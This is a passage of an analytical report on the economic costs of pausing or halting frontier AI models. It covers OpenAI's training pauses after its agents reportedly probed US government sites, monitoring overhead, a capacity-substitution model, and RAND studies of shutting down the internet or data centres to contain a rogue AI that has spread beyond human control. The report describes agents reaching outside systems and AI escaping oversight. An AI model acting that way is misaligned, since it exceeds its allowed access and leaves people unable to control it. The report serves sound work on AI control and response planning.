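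OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. Most of the work may have stopped for only about six days, because the company did not announce the wider pause until 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

OpenAI has not published a dollar figure for either pause. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but this described the whole effort to meet its new security standards, including the engineering work. How much of that came from the pause is unknown.

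Some of the costs continue after work resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. At that rate, ten weeks of monitoring uses as much computing as two weeks of the work, so over a year the safeguard could easily cost more than the pause that led to it. OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run it stopped on 20 September. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task, so some of the computing used on the old one was probably wasted.

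A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic might release models on different timetables while both were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. By late September, however, Anthropic had stopped non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, according to 北京商报. A sale that OpenAI loses to Anthropic is a cost to OpenAI, but the customer still gets a model.

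### Training, research use and customer inference

A halt to training harms customers only later, when an improved model arrives late or not at all. No service fails in the meantime, so an outage estimate can't measure this harm even roughly.

Suppose each month of research makes a company's models worth another $10 million a month to their users. A two-week pause puts the research half a month behind, which costs users about $5 million a month until the company catches up. A year-long halt costs $10 million in the first month, $20 million in the second and so on, for a total of $780 million. A two-year halt costs $3 billion, nearly four times as much for twice the time. Users would also remain behind after the halt ended, unless research then went faster than before.

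Many proposals for a class-wide halt would restrict new AI development but leave existing uses in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, calls for governments to stop dangerous advances in AI while people keep the safe applications they already have. Under this plan an online shop would keep its AI help desk. The main economic cost would be the loss of future improvements, which could be very valuable, particularly in medicine, but nobody's existing work would stop.

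Companies also use unreleased models internally to write code, run experiments and test other models. If this use stops, researchers can do much of the work by hand, but more slowly, which also delays the next model. Safety research slows down too, which is why OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new secure systems first. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A halt that covered those models would weaken its defences at a dangerous time.

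OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training, which is a good reason to stop internal use separately from customer use. The company has also made such halts quicker, and can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists Control Room, a system introduced on 9 November for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Stopping a job this way does not require turning off the data centre or the other jobs in it.

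Of the three, only the loss of customer inference resembles an outage, because people who were using a model suddenly can't. OpenAI was earning roughly $110 million a day by August, and neither pause shut down the services that brought in that money. The two pauses therefore show that a company can stop frontier research for days or weeks and stay in business, but they provide almost no evidence about what would happen if it stopped serving customers.

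### When the alternatives stop as well

A halt to all frontier inference would leave every user with a weaker model or none. The loss would depend heavily on which models the authorities included. If the June order had covered Opus 4.8 as well as Fable 5, many programmers would have had to use a model closer to GPT-5.5, the weakest of the three on the programming benchmark.

According to the earlier estimate from GitHub data, losing only the most autonomous agents would set a developer back far less than losing every AI tool. Programmers might therefore lose much less from a halt that left last year's models running than from one that stopped all models.

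Even a good substitute is no use to people who can't get access to it. AI companies pay a great deal for chips and have little reason to keep large numbers of them idle. On 4 March 2026, a scheduling fault reduced the capacity available to OpenAI's models for about half an hour, and some developers' requests slowed down or failed. The incident shows that a shortage of capacity can cause failures even when the models themselves still work. OpenAI did not say how much capacity it had lost, so the incident doesn't show how much it normally has to spare.

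A hypothetical example shows how the shortage could grow. Five companies each run one frontier model that handles 100 requests an hour and has enough chips for 120. If a model stops, its users switch to the other frontier models, which do the work 90% as well. When those are full, users turn to older models and open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). These do the work 60% as well but have room for only 100 more requests an hour in total. People and older software do the remaining work, delivering 20% of its normal value.

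If one model stops, the other four can take 80 of its 100 requests and deliver 72 requests' worth of value. The older models take the remaining 20 and deliver 12, so retained value is 0.84. If all five stop, the older models can take only 100 of the 500 requests and people have to handle the other 400, so retained value is 0.28.

| Frontier models halted | Retained value, chips idle | Share of all value lost, chips idle | Retained value, chips reused | Share of all value lost, chips reused |
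|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 3% | 0.90 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 16% | 0.90 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 34% | 0.90 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 53% | 0.90 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 72% | 0.60 | 40% |

If the halted models' chips stand idle, stopping all five models costs more than 22 times as much as stopping one. Adding up the costs of stopping each model alone would badly underestimate the loss, because each of those costs is estimated with the other four models still available.

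In the last two columns, the chips' owners instead use them to run the best model still permitted. As long as one frontier model remains, it can take over all the work, and the loss grows slowly. The loss jumps when the fifth model stops and everyone has to use older ones. Even then, reusing the chips cuts the loss from 72% to 40%, assuming that an older model needs no more chips per request than a frontier one.

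Real results would probably fall between the two cases. A company can load its own older model onto its chips, but it can't run a rival's model unless the rival agrees to supply it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already host other companies' models in their clouds, so they could reassign chips more easily. A halt to training would also free some training chips to answer customers' requests.

Retained value also depends on who gets the scarce capacity. Suppose a fifth of the requests account for 60% of the value. If those requests got all the places on the older models, retained value in the worst case would rise from 0.28 to 0.44. Higher prices would help some of the most valuable requests get places, but a hospital might lose its place to an advertising agency with more money. Users could also run less urgent jobs at night, when the remaining models are less busy, so some work would be delayed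 rather than lost.

The OpenRouter traffic figures from June can't test any of this because users had plenty of other models, and neither can Italy's ChatGPT block, because few people depended on chatbots at the time.

The AWS outage figures still allow a rough estimate. If a tenth of the disrupted activity had needed AI, and a halt to all frontier models had destroyed 72% of its value, the loss over the same fourteen and a half hours would have been about $41 million, compared with a middle estimate of $3.45 million for losing one model. If all of the activity had needed AI, the loss would have been $414 million, not far below the cost of the outage. An outage figure is therefore a better guide to the cost of a halt when more of the economy depends on AI and fewer fallbacks survive the halt.

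That calculation covers businesses but not what people lose at home. The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is more useful for estimating that loss because it covered all AI tools at once. At its average price of $124.50 a month, a halt that affected 100 million people would cost them about $415 million a day. That figure is too high for a halt that spared older models, and a small minority of users pushes the average up. Still, it suggests that a long class-wide halt could cost more than any cloud outage so far.

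### When stopping a model means shutting down infrastructure

These estimates hold only if somebody can stop the models and leave everything else running. If a dangerous model had spread across many machines belonging to other people, the authorities might have to shut down data centres or networks to stop it. Payments, shops and phone lines that relied on the same infrastructure would also fail, and an outage figure would be a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost.

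*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, considers the most extreme version of this problem. It assumes that an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and is likely to cause a catastrophe. It then examines measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, including shutting down the global internet.

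Vermeer expects such a shutdown, without preparation, to cause "massive economic harm" and serious harm to people's well-being. Industrial control systems, banks, traffic control, public safety services and armed forces all rely on the internet. The damage would depend on which of them failed and for how long, and Vermeer does not put a dollar figure on it. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more generally that countries should make resilience a core part of their AI strategies.

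The October 2025 AWS outage gives a faint idea of the scale. It began when one database in one region lost its address records. If the organisations that run the root of the domain name system switched it off, then according to Vermeer, most name lookups worldwide would probably fail after a day. Parametrix's cost estimate for the AWS outage would be far too low for such a shutdown, even without counting any deaths caused by the loss of public safety systems.

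A complete internet shutdown may not be possible. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer also notes that a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. People would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

The paper casts even more doubt on using nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics on the ground. The explosions could wreck the power grid, and other countries might mistake them for a nuclear attack. A third option, specialised AI tools that hunt for the rogue system, would do less damage to infrastructure, but no one knows whether they would work or stay under control.

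Vermeer leaves local measures out of the analysis, but suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region might be better when the authorities know where the AI is. The AWS outage of October 2025 is a much closer comparison for a local power cut. Its cost would probably still be too low an estimate for a region full of cloud data centres, because servers that were already running stayed healthy during the outage, whereas a power cut would stop them all. A power cut would also affect every cloud company in the area. Vermeer cites an estimate that data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, carried 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016.

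However, the cost of cutting a site's power depends on what else is in the building. A site built mainly for AI chips may have few banks or shops among its tenants, so cutting its power might cost little more than halting the models there. The authorities could also warn other tenants before a planned cut, if there was time.

RAND has also tested how officials might weigh such measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise, run four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are still spreading.

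In all four exercises, the players doubted that the United States could shut down the affected systems on a large scale. They wanted to know which systems were most dangerous and how to switch off only those. They thought it sensible to isolate data centres that might be compromised, whoever was behind the attack. Once they knew an AI was responsible, their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

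The players expected their emergency measures to have serious side effects on the economy and society, but did not know how serious, and asked for estimates. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. When they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards stronger action, even if disruptive.

Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four exercises, and analysts filled the rest. Playing an adviser for two hours is also much easier than cutting off a real city's water controls. Vermeer helped write the exercise report as well, so the two RAND studies aren't fully independent. According to both, though, nobody had a good estimate of the side effects.

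Neither of OpenAI's pauses required anything this drastic. The models reached systems outside the company, but OpenAI could stop the jobs on its own computers without taking other people's services offline. The infrastructure losses become relevant only if a halt comes too late or the people in charge of a model can't carry it out.

A large outage figure can also be an argument for halting a model early. One rough estimate put customers' losses from the Fable suspension at about $60 million. Suppose a similar halt would certainly prevent a model from spreading, and that if the model did spread, the authorities would have to shut down a cloud region at a cost of $575 million, the midpoint of Parametrix's AWS estimate. The early halt would then be worth its cost if the chance of the model spreading without it was above about 10%. If the alternative was an internet shutdown costing $60 billion,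 an invented figure that may be much too low, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough.
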